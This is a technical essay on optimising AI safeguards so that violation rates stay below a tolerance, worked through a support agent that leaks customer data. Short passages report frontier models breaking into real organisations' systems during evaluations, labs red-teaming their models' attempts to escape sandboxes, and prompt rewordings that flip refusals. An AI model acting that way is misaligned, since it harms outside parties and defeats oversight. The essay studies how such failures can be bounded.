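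The company can also estimate the loss of usefulness. Suppose strict filter weights prevent disclosures in every session of the declared set but hand 8% of harmless sessions to a person, while looser weights hand over 0.5% and allow 1,000 disclosures a year. The strict weights cause about 750,000 extra handovers a year. At €4 each, that is €3 million, or €3,000 per disclosure prevented.

That may be a fair price for preventing the leak of an address, but probably not for a parcel number. The calculation also assumes that staff never disclose another customer's data themselves, and the company should include the violation rate of any fallback. If staff make this mistake in 1 of every 5,000 handovers, the extra handovers cause 150 new disclosures, and the price per disclosure prevented rises to about €3,500.

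### What a log can refute and what it cannot establish

A single confirmed disclosure by the new agent disproves the claim that it never discloses, but a hundred thousand clean sessions do not prove it, because an agent that fails only outside the log would produce the same log as one that never fails. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, and the log can contain only a minute fraction of them.

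One clean run of a logged session doesn't show that system A will always pass that session, since it passes any given session 99.9% of the time. Similarity to a session that passed is also weak evidence that a new session will pass. Levy and Perl cite a study in which small changes to a prompt's form that preserved its meaning switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

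Gaps in the logs matter less for a chance constraint than for a worst-case claim. Unlogged sessions affect the violation rate only in proportion to their probability, and if failing sessions were common, a fair sample would probably include some. A worst-case claim covers every session, however rare, so a failure in a single unexamined session would make it false.

More testing can reduce the chance of a surprise but cannot eliminate it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The developer runs the system on sampled tasks and marks each failure as a known kind or a new one. After each task, the method updates an upper bound on the probability that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The developer stops when the bound falls below a chosen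 tolerance, and the guarantee remains valid even though the test results determined when to stop.

Li and colleagues prove that this probability never rises and tends to zero as testing goes on. They note that even arbitrarily long observation may not reveal every kind of failure. They exclude repeats of failures the developer has already seen from their bound, reasoning that the developer can fix or plan for those. If the support company has found a way its agent discloses data and has not fixed it, the agent's violation rate may be far above the bound.

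Checking scenarios can prove a claim about every scenario only when all of them can be checked. If the refund form has 12 reason codes and 3 account types, and ordinary deterministic code processes them, the company can run all 36 combinations. If they all pass, the claim is proven for the declared set.

### Proof and removal

For larger sets, the company needs an argument that covers many scenarios at once. Researchers have proved properties of neural networks this way, including a small network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. According to Levy and Perl, such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and require full access to the network's internals. One exact method worked on 300-neuron networks but did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. These methods are far from being able to prove a property of everything a large language model might write.

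The software around the model is much simpler. Suppose each of the filter's ten warning signs is either 0 or 1, no weight is negative, and the filter blocks any total above 5. If the company gives the sign for a mismatched account number a weight of 6, every draft that sets off this sign scores at least 6, so the filter blocks it whatever the customer typed and whatever the other nine signs show. This proof covers an unlimited number of sessions, but only those in which the sign detects the mismatch.

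Removing the capability is stronger. The company can have the database return only records that belong to the logged-in account. An agent without access to other customers' records cannot disclose them, however cleverly someone asks. The company still has to check for other ways the data could reach the agent, such as a memory shared between sessions or a note in one customer's file that mentions another. The agent also loses some functions, such as telling a customer when a friend's gift will arrive.

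A capability stays removed only while the barrier blocking it holds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI had strengthened its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It concluded that sandboxing, or running a model inside a closed environment, should not be the only safeguard. It now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and adds monitoring in case they succeed.

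### Numerical tolerances in 2025 and 2026

Few developers or official bodies have published a numerical limit on how often a model may fail. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two. The company could release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits that December. The 2026 version, in force since June, has neither. xAI now requires risks to be "acceptable", with unspecified safety margins.

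AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI did not specify whether its earlier figure of 1 in 20 applied when users were trying to get around the safeguards. The omission makes a large difference. If the 5% is spread evenly over all restricted questions, as in system A, someone who asks the same question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. If it is concentrated, as in system B, the model answers the same 5% of restricted questions every time they are asked.

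The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong describes how xAI treated the other threshold. xAI said a coding model's MASK results raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The threshold as written had no such exception.

Other developers describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 3% on how well it defined its risk tolerance, and recommended stating the largest acceptable risk as a probability and severity.

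Official bodies have been more willing to quantify severity than probability. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but gives no figure for either word. Levy and Perl reviewed major AI frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the main American risk-management framework, and found none that specifies an acceptable level of risk numerically. They propose that an authority publicly set the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system.

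The United Nations body for vehicle standards took a different approach to self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that it approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June. The draft set no single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers instead have to present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The drafts relied more on safety cases and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. A safety case can include evidence that no single number captures,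 but the manufacturer still has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

### Choosing rule by rule

The support company can require its agent to satisfy some constraints in every scenario and others in most scenarios. The volumes and tolerances below are illustrative.

| Rule | Harm from one violation | Who selects the scenario | Sessions a year | Fallback | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
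| Show no other customer's records | Permanent | Anyone with an account | 10 million | Handover to a person | Every scenario, through database permissions; a tolerance for leaks by other routes |
| Change no address without an identity check | Serious, slow to repair | Anyone with an account | 200,000 | Refuse the change | Every scenario, through a check in ordinary code |
| Refund no more than the price | Recoverable | Customers, some dishonest | 500,000 | Hold the payment | Every scenario, through a limit in the refund tool |
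| Refund only genuine complaints | Recoverable | Customers, some dishonest | 500,000 | A person reviews the claim | Most scenarios below €200; a person decides above that |
| Give the right delivery date | Small | Chance | 4 million | Send a correction | Most scenarios, at 1 in 1,000 |
| Close accounts only for their owners | Permanent | Anyone with an account | 20,000 | None yet | Withhold the tool until there is a proof or a fallback |

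The refund limit is in the "every" group, although the harm is small, because the refund tool can easily enforce it by comparing two numbers. Deciding whether a complaint is genuine takes judgement, so the company has to accept some mistakes there. The account-closing tool belongs in the "every" group despite its low volume, because an opponent needs only one failure, even if 20,000 sessions would produce few by accident.

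Kim and colleagues' method uses this kind of mixture. Each constraint has its own threshold, and they use chance constraints for conditions that a system cannot be certain it has met, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmless. A developer can also vary the requirement by user. Under its 2026 framework, xAI may reserve a model's full functions for a limited set of trusted parties, which reduces the number of people who can look for exceptions.

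For the first rule in the table, database permissions cover direct access to other customers' records, and the filter has to catch leaks by other routes, such as the notes in customer files. If the company tolerates these remaining leaks in 1.4 of every million sessions, the rate its privacy team can handle, it needs about 2.1 million sessions without a violation to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit, but its log has only 100,000 sessions.

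## Optimising against a declared set of scenarios

Robust optimisation can support a limit as low as 1.4 leaks in a million sessions with less data than testing needs, because it relies more on assumptions about how sessions can differ. The company declares an uncertainty set, replaces the constraint with its worst case over that set, and searches for the weights that meet this stricter constraint while blocking the fewest harmless replies. The result also covers unlogged sessions that lie in the set.

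Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* lists three assumptions behind this approach. The designer makes every decision before learning which scenario will occur and can't tolerate any violation. The designer also protects fully against the scenarios in the set and does not care what happens outside it. The company can accept the first two for its disclosure rule but can't really accept the last, because a leak harms a customer whether or not the session was in the set.

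### From a set to a single condition

Suppose a small model now scores each warning sign imprecisely, and the filter still blocks any reply whose total exceeds 5. When a reply leaks a namesake's address, three signs usually add 4, 3 and 1.5, for a total of 8.5. These contributions can be wrong by up to 2, 1.2 and 0.6 respectively.

Write *y*ᵢ for the largest possible error in contribution *i*, and ζᵢ for the fraction of that error that actually occurs, between −1 and 1. The filter catches the leak for every ζ in the set if

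usual total − (largest value of *y*₁ζ₁ + … + *y*ₙζₙ over the set) > 5.

This single condition, called the robust counterpart, replaces infinitely many conditions, one for each possible combination of errors. Its form depends on the set.

In a **box** uncertainty set, every error can take its worst value at the same time, so the largest sum is *y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ. Allen Soyster studied this kind of protection for linear problems in 1973.

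**Ellipsoid.** The errors satisfy ζ₁² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω², so they can't all be large together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest sum is Ω√(*y*₁² + … + *y*ₙ²). Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski developed this approach from the late 1990s, as did Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-authors.

**Budget.** Each ζᵢ stays between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to at most Γ. The worst case allots Γ to the largest errors first, so when Γ is a whole number, the largest sum is the sum of the Γ largest *y*ᵢ. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed this set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004).

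| Set | Largest loss | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Budget of two errors | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Ellipsoid with Ω = 1 | √(4 + 1.44 + 0.36) ≈ 2.4 | 6.1 |

With the box, the total can fall to 4.7 and the leak gets through, so the company has to raise the weights and block more harmless replies. With a budget of two, the current weights are enough, but the filter will still miss the leak if all three scores fall short at once.

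### A probability bound from a smaller set

If the company knows something about how the errors arise, it can use a set much smaller than the box and still limit how often the filter fails. Suppose the ζᵢ are independent, average zero and lie between −1 and 1. Let *S* be the sum of the *y*ᵢζᵢ and ‖*y*‖ the square root of *y*₁² + … + *y*ₙ². For any *t* > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P{*S* > Ω‖*y*‖} ≤ (mean of exp(*tS*)) / exp(*t*Ω‖*y*‖).

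Because the errors are independent, the mean of exp(*tS*) is the product of the means of exp(*ty*ᵢζᵢ). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, limits each of these to exp(*t*²*y*ᵢ²/2). The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(*t*²‖*y*‖²/2 − *t*Ω‖*y*‖). This is smallest at *t* = Ω/‖*y*‖, where it equals

exp(−Ω²/2).

To keep the probability below ε, the company sets Ω = √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is 3.72 for ε = 0.001.

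Suppose the company expands its filter to 100 signs, each of which can change the total by up to 1. With the box, leaking replies must usually score 100 above the threshold. With the ellipsoid, a margin of 37.2 is enough, because ‖*y*‖ is 10. Nemirovski's formula for the budget that gives the same guarantee, √(2*n* ln(1/ε)), also comes to 37.2.

The errors that occur may never lie in the ellipsoid. If each ζᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the sum of their squares is always 100, far more than Ω² = 13.8. The filter still misses only about 1 leaking reply in 11,000, because independent errors in a sum tend to cancel. This guarantee therefore differs from the one the company got by proving a rule for all single-holder accounts, which came from covering most scenarios.

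Cancellation helps only when there are enough errors. With *n* equal errors, the ellipsoid needs a smaller margin than the box only if *n* is greater than Ω², which means at least 14 errors for this tolerance. For the original filter, with ten signs and unit errors, the ellipsoid would need a margin of 11.8 and the box only 10, so the company should use the box there.

If the agent drafts a leaking reply in 1 session in 1,000 and the filter misses at most 0.1% of those replies, the violation rate is at most 1 in a million. This is within the limit of 1.4 in a million, though the log alone is not enough to establish this. But the bound holds only if every kind of leaking reply has the necessary margin, and a leak that sets off no warning signs has no margin.

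### Errors with a common cause

The same small model scores all 100 signs, so a faulty update, or a reply in a language it handles badly, can distort every score at once. Suppose this happens in 1% of replies, and in half of those every score falls by the full amount. The filter then misses about 0.5% of leaks, five times the tolerance. Each error still lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero. If the errors are otherwise independent coin flips, the correlation between any two is only 0.01, which the company could easily overlook. If all 100 errors always moved together, a margin of 37.2 would fail half the time.

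The company can model the shared cause separately. If that cause can shift each score by at most 0.2, and the independent part of each error is at most 0.8, the required margin is 20 + 0.8 × 37.2, or about 50. The shared part counts in full because it doesn't cancel. Bias also counts in full for the same reason. Nemirovski extends the bound to errors whose averages the designer knows only within a range. An average error of up to 0.05 per sign would add 5 to the margin.

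### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim's title, "The Price of Robustness", has become the usual name for the performance a designer gives up to be safe throughout the set. Nemirovski reports a test of how large that loss can be. He and his co-workers generated 768 inventory problems in which demand could differ from its forecast by 10% to 50%. They compared plans that fixed every order at the start with plans that could respond to the demand seen so far. Both kinds of plan had to work for every demand in the set.

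In 38% of the problems, the fixed plan cost no more than the responsive one. In 11% it cost more than ten times as much, and in 15% no fixed plan worked. The best responsive plan is usually too hard to compute, but plans that made each order a linear function of past demand did as well in all 768 problems. The support company can use the same idea by letting the filter's threshold depend on what it learns during the session, such as whether the customer has a namesake. The filter can then be strict in sessions where the customer has one, without blocking harmless replies in the others.

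The calculation is easy for the filter because its total is linear in the errors. With a box or a budget, the counterpart is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Crespo and colleagues warn that worst-case problems are generally intractable even when the requirements are convex, which usually makes optimisation manageable. A common remedy is a safe approximation, a stricter condition that a computer can check. Every configuration that passes it meets the original requirement, although some good configurations fail. For a language model's free text, developers instead search for inputs that cause violations. This search can't provide a guarantee, which requires an upper limit on how bad the worst case is, because it gives only a lower limit.

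The set can start from a log. Crespo and colleagues surround each recorded flying condition with a small region of similar conditions and design the wing to cope with those too. If the regions are too small, the wing may become unstable in practice, and if they are too large, it will be heavier than necessary. The company could similarly surround each logged session with rewordings of the customer's messages, but it would still have to decide how different a rewording may be.

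### Sets of probability distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation treats the mix of scenarios as the uncertain quantity. The developer usually builds the ambiguity set around a reference distribution, such as the one in the log. The set's radius is the largest distance from the reference that the developer allows.

Suppose the agent overpays in 0.1% of refund sessions and comes within €5 of the limit in another 0.6%. Claims for damaged goods make up 0.5% of refund sessions, and the agent overpays in 10% of them, compared with about 0.05% of the other sessions. The next table ignores sampling error.

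| Ambiguity set | What may change | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.01 | Up to 1% of the probability moves to any scenarios | 1.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.01 | Known scenarios become more or less common | 0.8% |
| Wasserstein, each refund moving by at most €5 | The scenarios themselves change slightly | 0.7% |
| Groups, with damage claims at most 2% | The shares of known groups | 0.25% |

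**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A violation is an event, so its probability can rise by at most the set's radius. If the set includes distributions over scenarios missing from the log, it can also cover a new kind of session that makes up no more than 1% of traffic.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how strongly one distribution reweights another. For a new distribution *Q* and a reference P, it is the sum over all scenarios of *Q*(*s*) ln(*Q*(*s*)/P(*s*)). Let *r* be the measured violation rate and *q* the rate under *Q*. The smallest reweighting that raises the rate from *r* to *q* multiplies the probability of every violating scenario by *q*/*r* and that of every other scenario by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*). Its divergence is

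*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

The worst violation rate is the largest *q* for which this expression is within the radius. With a measured rate of *r* = 0.001, the expression is about 0.0097 at *q* = 0.008 and 0.0101 at *q* = 0.0082. A radius of 0.01 therefore allows a violation rate of about 0.8%, eight times the measured rate.

**Wasserstein distance** measures how far scenarios have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the strictest version, no scenario may move further than the radius. Every new violation must then come from an old session that broke the rule or came within that distance of breaking it, so the company can count near misses as violations. With a radius of €5, it would count refunds that overpay or come within €5 of the limit, which make up 0.7%. Other versions limit only the average movement, so a few scenarios may move a long way.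 If every refund is €20 below the limit and the average movement is at most €0.10, up to 0.5% of refunds could still reach the limit.

**Worst-group sets** allow the shares of known groups to change but keep behaviour within each group fixed. If damage claims rise to 2% of refund sessions, the violation rate is 2% × 10% + 98% × 0.05%, or about 0.25%. With no limit on the shares, the worst possible rate is 10%, the rate for damage claims. The company needs to know which group each session belongs to, and the result doesn't cover a change in the kind of damage customers report.

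### Choosing the radius

If next year's sessions came from the same distribution as the log, the radius would only have to cover sampling error, and it could shrink as the log grew. To cover real change, the company has to estimate how much the traffic will shift, which it can do by comparing past months. Suppose the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two months was 0.004, and the company chooses a radius of 0.01 to be cautious. That would cover a kind of session growing from 50% to 57% of traffic, or from 0.5% to about 1.8%. But a year provides only twelve months to compare, and none of them shows what will happen when the company launches a new tool or when fraudsters discover the refund form.

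*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows a radius large enough to include the true distribution. It adds that, if the radius is unknown, the designer can tune it to trade performance against robustness, as is common in this field. A tuned radius may work well in tests, but the guarantee still depends on the unchecked assumption that it is large enough to include the true distribution.

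The type of distance matters as much as the radius. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, notes that in language-model training the whole ambiguity set, not just its radius, determines which shifts the model is protected against. A Kullback–Leibler set around the log can't include joint accounts at any radius, because the log gives them probability zero and any distribution that includes them is therefore infinitely far away.

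A similar problem arises when the log contains no disclosures. Reweighting the logged sessions can't produce any, so the worst rate is zero for every radius. The company should start from an upper bound on the rate instead of the measured zero. With no disclosures in 100,000 sessions, that bound is about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. With a radius of 0.01, the worst rate is then about 0.28%, more than 90 times the bound.

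For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the radius can be at most about 0.00005. This would allow a kind of session to grow from 0.5% of traffic to 0.57%, but an ordinary sales campaign could cause a larger increase. Working backwards from the tolerance is often more useful than choosing a radius in advance, because the company can ask its sales staff whether such a small change is plausible.

### Language models and controllers

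Direct preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, using a person's or a scoring model's preference between the two. People in other places or at other times may prefer different answers. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimise the largest average loss over an ambiguity set containing all distributions near the training data. One version of their method measures nearness by Wasserstein distance and the other by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

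They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one automatic scorer, then tested them against different objectives. They report that both robust versions consistently outperformed the standard method. They also prove, for a simplified class of models, that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of preference pairs. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data. But even with perfect training, the method would not bound the model's violation rate, because it controls an average loss, albeit under the worst distribution.

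*TPO* (2026) divides the shift into three levels: the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for a given prompt and pair of answers. It leaves the distribution of candidate answers unchanged because the dataset is fixed. The support company couldn't do the same, because the new agent will write answers that the old one never wrote. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes that systematic mistakes by the people or models that label the preferences are another problem.

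When a controller learns by trial and error in a simulator, it is uncertain how the real world will respond to its actions. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a controller may satisfy a safety constraint in simulation and violate it after deployment. Both that paper and *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) require the constraint to hold under the worst model of the world in an uncertainty set. Both use rectangular sets, which let the error for each situation and action vary separately and so, like the box, allow every error to be at its worst at once. These sets can be needlessly strict, but computing the worst case for other shapes is generally intractable.

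Cherenson and colleagues test a safeguard similar to the support company's handover to a person. A fast main controller drives a vehicle until a slower, safer backup takes over. At each step, their method simulates 1,000 futures for each possible switching time. It counts a future as a failure if its margin is too small to withstand the largest shift in the Wasserstein set. It then chooses the latest switching time at which an upper bound on the failure rate is acceptable.

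In simulations of a vehicle avoiding obstacles from 25 random starting points, with a tolerance of 10%, the method was safe in 96% of runs. Four other methods were safe in between 4% and 28%, although for two of them the unsafe runs included those in which they found no solution. A simulated racing car completed 92% of its half laps instead of 76%, and its average speed fell only from 52.5 to 51.6 metres per second. A simulated F-16 flew safely through a canyon in 88% of runs instead of 40%. The main controllers were conventional programs, but the method does not depend on how the main controller works. The full guarantee did not apply to the car or the jet because nobody had formally verified their backups.

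The obstacle tests also show that robustness can delay the vehicle or keep it from reaching its goal. When the researchers increased the radius from 0.01 to 0.5, the average time to reach the goal rose from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds. Safety rose from 92% to 96%, a difference of one starting point out of 25. With the smaller radius and a tolerance of 1% instead of 5%, the vehicle used its backup controller all the time and never reached its goal.

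### When the declared set omits what happens

A correct calculation gives no protection if the declared set leaves out the scenario that occurs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes test runs in which models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

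The support company could make the same mistake. It might declare only scenarios in which the database returns just the logged-in customer's records. If someone gives the agent the wrong permissions, every session falls outside that set, and enlarging the ellipsoid for the filter's errors or the radius around the log would not correct this. Before release, and after every change to the database, the company should try to retrieve other customers' records through the agent's account. If any attempt succeeds, it should take the agent out of service until it has corrected the permissions.

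## Optimising for most scenarios from a sample

The support company can draw sessions from its log instead of declaring a set, and look for filter weights that keep the violation rate below a tolerance. It doesn't need to assume anything about the distribution behind the log. The guarantee covers most sessions from that distribution, but holds only if the log is a fair sample of next year's traffic and the company knows what the new agent would write in each logged session.

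### Why the violation rate is hard to optimise

Optimisation software usually improves a configuration in small steps, so it needs a measure that shows which small changes help. The violation rate rarely shows this, because each session counts as 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A function with this jump is called an indicator. Most slight changes to the filter's weights leave every session's count the same, but occasionally one flips a session from 0 to 1.

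The set of acceptable configurations can also fail to be convex, as most fast methods require. In a convex set, any mixture of two acceptable configurations is acceptable too. Suppose the filter has only two warning signs and the sample contains two leaking replies, one that sets off only the first sign and one that sets off only the second. The company tolerates one miss. Weights of 6 and 0 catch the first leak, and weights of 0 and 6 catch the second, so both configurations are acceptable. With weights halfway between them, at 3 and 3, each leak scores 3, which is below the threshold of 5, so both get through.

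With more leaks, the company also has to decide which ones to miss. If the sample contains 100 leaking replies and the tolerance allows ten misses, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them. *ROBIST* (Starreveld, Jin and colleagues, 2024) names two common ways to handle this. One is mixed-integer optimisation, which searches through such combinations. The other replaces the constraint with a stricter, convex one, such as the conditional value-at-risk constraint that Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro proposed for this purpose in 2007.

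### Stricter constraints that are easier to handle

The usual trick is to replace the indicator with a function φ that is never smaller. If φ(*z*) is at least 1 whenever *z* > 0 and never negative, the average of φ(*g*) is at least the violation rate. Keeping that average at or below ε therefore keeps the violation rate at or below ε as well. Two popular choices are

ramp: φ(*z*) = max(1 + *cz*, 0)  exponential: φ(*z*) = exp(*cz*),

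where *c* > 0 sets the steepness.

In the refund rule, *g* is the overpayment in euros. Suppose the agent overpays by €10 in 0.1% of sessions, stays €2.50 below the limit in 0.6%, and stays €20 below it in the rest. With *c* = 0.2, the ramp counts each overpayment as 3 violations, each near miss as half a violation and the other sessions as zero. The average is 0.3% + 0.3% = 0.6%, six times the true violation rate. With *c* = 0.4, the ramp counts each overpayment as 5 violations and each near miss as zero, so the average falls to 0.5%, the lowest that any value of *c* gives.

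If the software may choose *c*, the ramp constraint becomes the conditional value-at-risk constraint. In the example, the worst 0.5% of sessions are the 0.1% that overpay by €10 and another 0.4% that stay €2.50 below the limit. Their mean overpayment is zero, counting amounts below the limit as negative, so the agent just meets the requirement at a tolerance of 0.5%. No other convex φ is less strict, because every nonnegative convex function that reaches 1 at zero lies on or above some ramp.

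The exponential penalises large violations much more heavily than the ramp does. With *c* = 0.2, an overpayment of €100 counts as 21 violations on the ramp and about 485 million on the exponential. The exponential is convenient in proofs, though, and the bound exp(−Ω²/2) for the filter's independent errors came from it.

Neither function works with a count of disclosures. A session with no disclosures has *g* = 0, where both functions equal 1, so every harmless session would count as a violation. The company needs a margin instead, such as how far a leaking reply's total exceeds the filter's threshold.

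### The scenario approach

Applied to a sample, these substitutes limit the violation rate in the sample. The scenario approach also bounds it in the population. The company draws *N* sessions independently and solves

minimise the cost of *x*, subject to *g*(*x*, *s*₁) ≤ 0, …, *g*(*x*, *s*ₙ) ≤ 0, with *n* = *N*.

The problem has no tolerance, because the configuration must satisfy the constraint in every sampled session. For the filter, each leaking reply in the sample must have a total that exceeds 5 by at least a small fixed amount, and sessions without a leaking reply add no constraints. The company minimises the average total of the harmless replies rather than the number blocked, because that number jumps in the same way as the violation count. The objective and constraints are then linear in the weights, so standard software solves the problem quickly.

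A perfect record on the sample is weak evidence by itself, because the company chose the weights to achieve it. The effect is easiest to calculate when the company chooses only one number. Suppose it wants the shortest time limit that fits all *N* sampled sessions, which is the length of the longest one. Let *L* be the length that a share ε of all sessions exceed. More than a share ε of future sessions will exceed the time limit only if every sampled session was shorter than *L*. Each session is shorter than *L* with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that all *N* are is (1 − ε)^*N*.

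Marco Campi and Simone Garatti extended this in 2008 to convex problems with *d* variables. If *x*\* is the solution found from the sample, then

P{*V*(*x*\*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* items from *N*. The right-hand side is the probability that a coin that lands heads with probability ε gives fewer than *d* heads in *N* tosses. With *d* = 1, only the term (1 − ε)^*N* remains. Each further variable gives the optimiser more freedom to fit the sample and adds a term to the sum.

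The theorem requires independent scenarios, a constraint that is convex in *x*, and a unique solution or a suitable tie-breaking rule. The constraint can depend on the session in any way, and P can be unknown. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) notes that the bound is exact for a class of problems, so no tighter bound can hold for all convex problems.

The filter has ten weights, so *d* = 10. Suppose the company wants a tolerance of ε = 1% and sets β, the chance of a false bound, at one in a million. A widely used shortcut is

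*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*) = 200 × (13.8 + 10),

which gives 4,764 sessions. Computing the sum exactly gives 3,260, almost a third fewer. For stricter tolerances the exact figures are:

| Tolerance | Sessions needed for ten weights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 327,000 |
| 1.4 in a million | about 23 million |

If the company uses all 100,000 logged sessions, the theorem supports a tolerance of about 3.3 in 10,000, or 3,300 disclosures a year. Its privacy team could handle at most 1.4 in a million, which is more than 200 times lower.

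### Support scenarios

Most sampled sessions have no influence on the final weights. A support scenario is one whose removal would change the solution. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proved in 2005 that a convex problem with *d* variables has at most *d* support scenarios. With two weights, for example, the best point of a linear problem usually lies at a corner where two constraints meet, and constraints further away don't affect it. At most ten of the 3,260 sessions can therefore be support scenarios for the filter.

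This limit explains why the number of variables appears in the theorem. Suppose the company draws one more session after solving the problem. If the new session violates the constraint, adding it to the sample would change the solution, so it would be a support scenario of the enlarged sample. All *N* + 1 sessions are equally likely to be the one drawn last, and at most *d* of them are support scenarios. The chance that the new session violates the constraint is therefore at most *d*/(*N* + 1), which for the filter is 10/3,261, or about 0.31%. This bounds the average violation rate over all possible samples. The theorem's 1% is higher because it has to hold for all but one sample in a million.

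A solution often has fewer support scenarios than variables, and the company can count them once it has solved the problem. It removes each session that lies exactly at the limit, solves again and checks whether the weights change. Garatti and Campi turn the count into lower and upper bounds on the violation rate. In the simpler version, which has only an upper bound, a solution with *k* support scenarios has a violation rate of at most the *v* between 0 and 1 that solves

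C(*N*, *k*)(1 − *v*)^(*N*−*k*) = (β/*N*) Σ C(*m*, *k*)(1 − *v*)^(*m*−*k*), summed from *m* = *k* to *N* − 1.

Because this bound adapts to the result, it can be better or worse than the 1% the company could have claimed before solving. For 3,260 sessions and β at one in a million, it is about 0.76% with three support scenarios and 1.19% with ten.

The benefit is largest in problems with many variables. Garatti and Campi tested a problem with 400 variables and 1,000 scenarios, solving it 100,000 times for each of two distributions. With so many variables, the 2008 theorem can't rule out violation rates around 40%. The violation rates differed widely between the two distributions, but in both cases they stayed close to the rate predicted from the number of support scenarios.

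### Discarding awkward scenarios

The solution has to satisfy every sampled session, so one odd session can make it much worse. Suppose one leaking reply shows only a minor warning sign that many harmless replies also show. To catch it, the filter has to give that sign a weight above 5, and it will then block all those harmless replies. The company may prefer to drop this session from the sample and solve again.

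It can't then carry on as if the session had never been there. Someone who looks at the sample before deciding what to drop can fit the weights more closely to what remains. A theorem that Campi and Garatti published in 2011 accounts for this. If the company discards *k* sessions and the final solution violates the constraint in all of them, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β as long as

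C(*k* + *d* − 1, *k*) Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N*−*i*) ≤ β, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* + *d* − 1.

The bound holds however the company chooses which sessions to discard, so the company can drop whichever ones improve the filter most. With ten discarded sessions, the factor in front of the sum is 92,378, and the company needs about 6,560 sessions instead of 3,260 for the same 1% tolerance.

The company can also penalise violations instead of removing sessions. Garatti and Campi let each sampled constraint fail by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0 and add ρ times the sum of these amounts to the objective being minimised. As ρ grows, the problem approaches the original one, in which no violation is allowed. They warn that two problems with the same share of violations in the sample can have quite different true violation rates. The number of support scenarios, suitably redefined, distinguishes them.

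Discarding scenarios suits a rule such as giving the right delivery date. For the disclosure rule, it would mean releasing a filter that the company knows would have missed ten recorded leaks. The statistical bound would be a poor defence if a customer complained about another leak of the same kind.

### Problems that are not convex

The company might want to adjust something other than ten weights, such as the wording of the agent's instructions. The problem is then no longer convex, and the limit of *d* support scenarios no longer applies. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, prove that the upper bound based on the count survives. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns scenarios into a decision, provided it meets three conditions:

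- The order of the scenarios makes no difference.
- Adding scenarios that the current decision already satisfies leaves the decision unchanged.
- Adding a scenario that it violates changes the decision.

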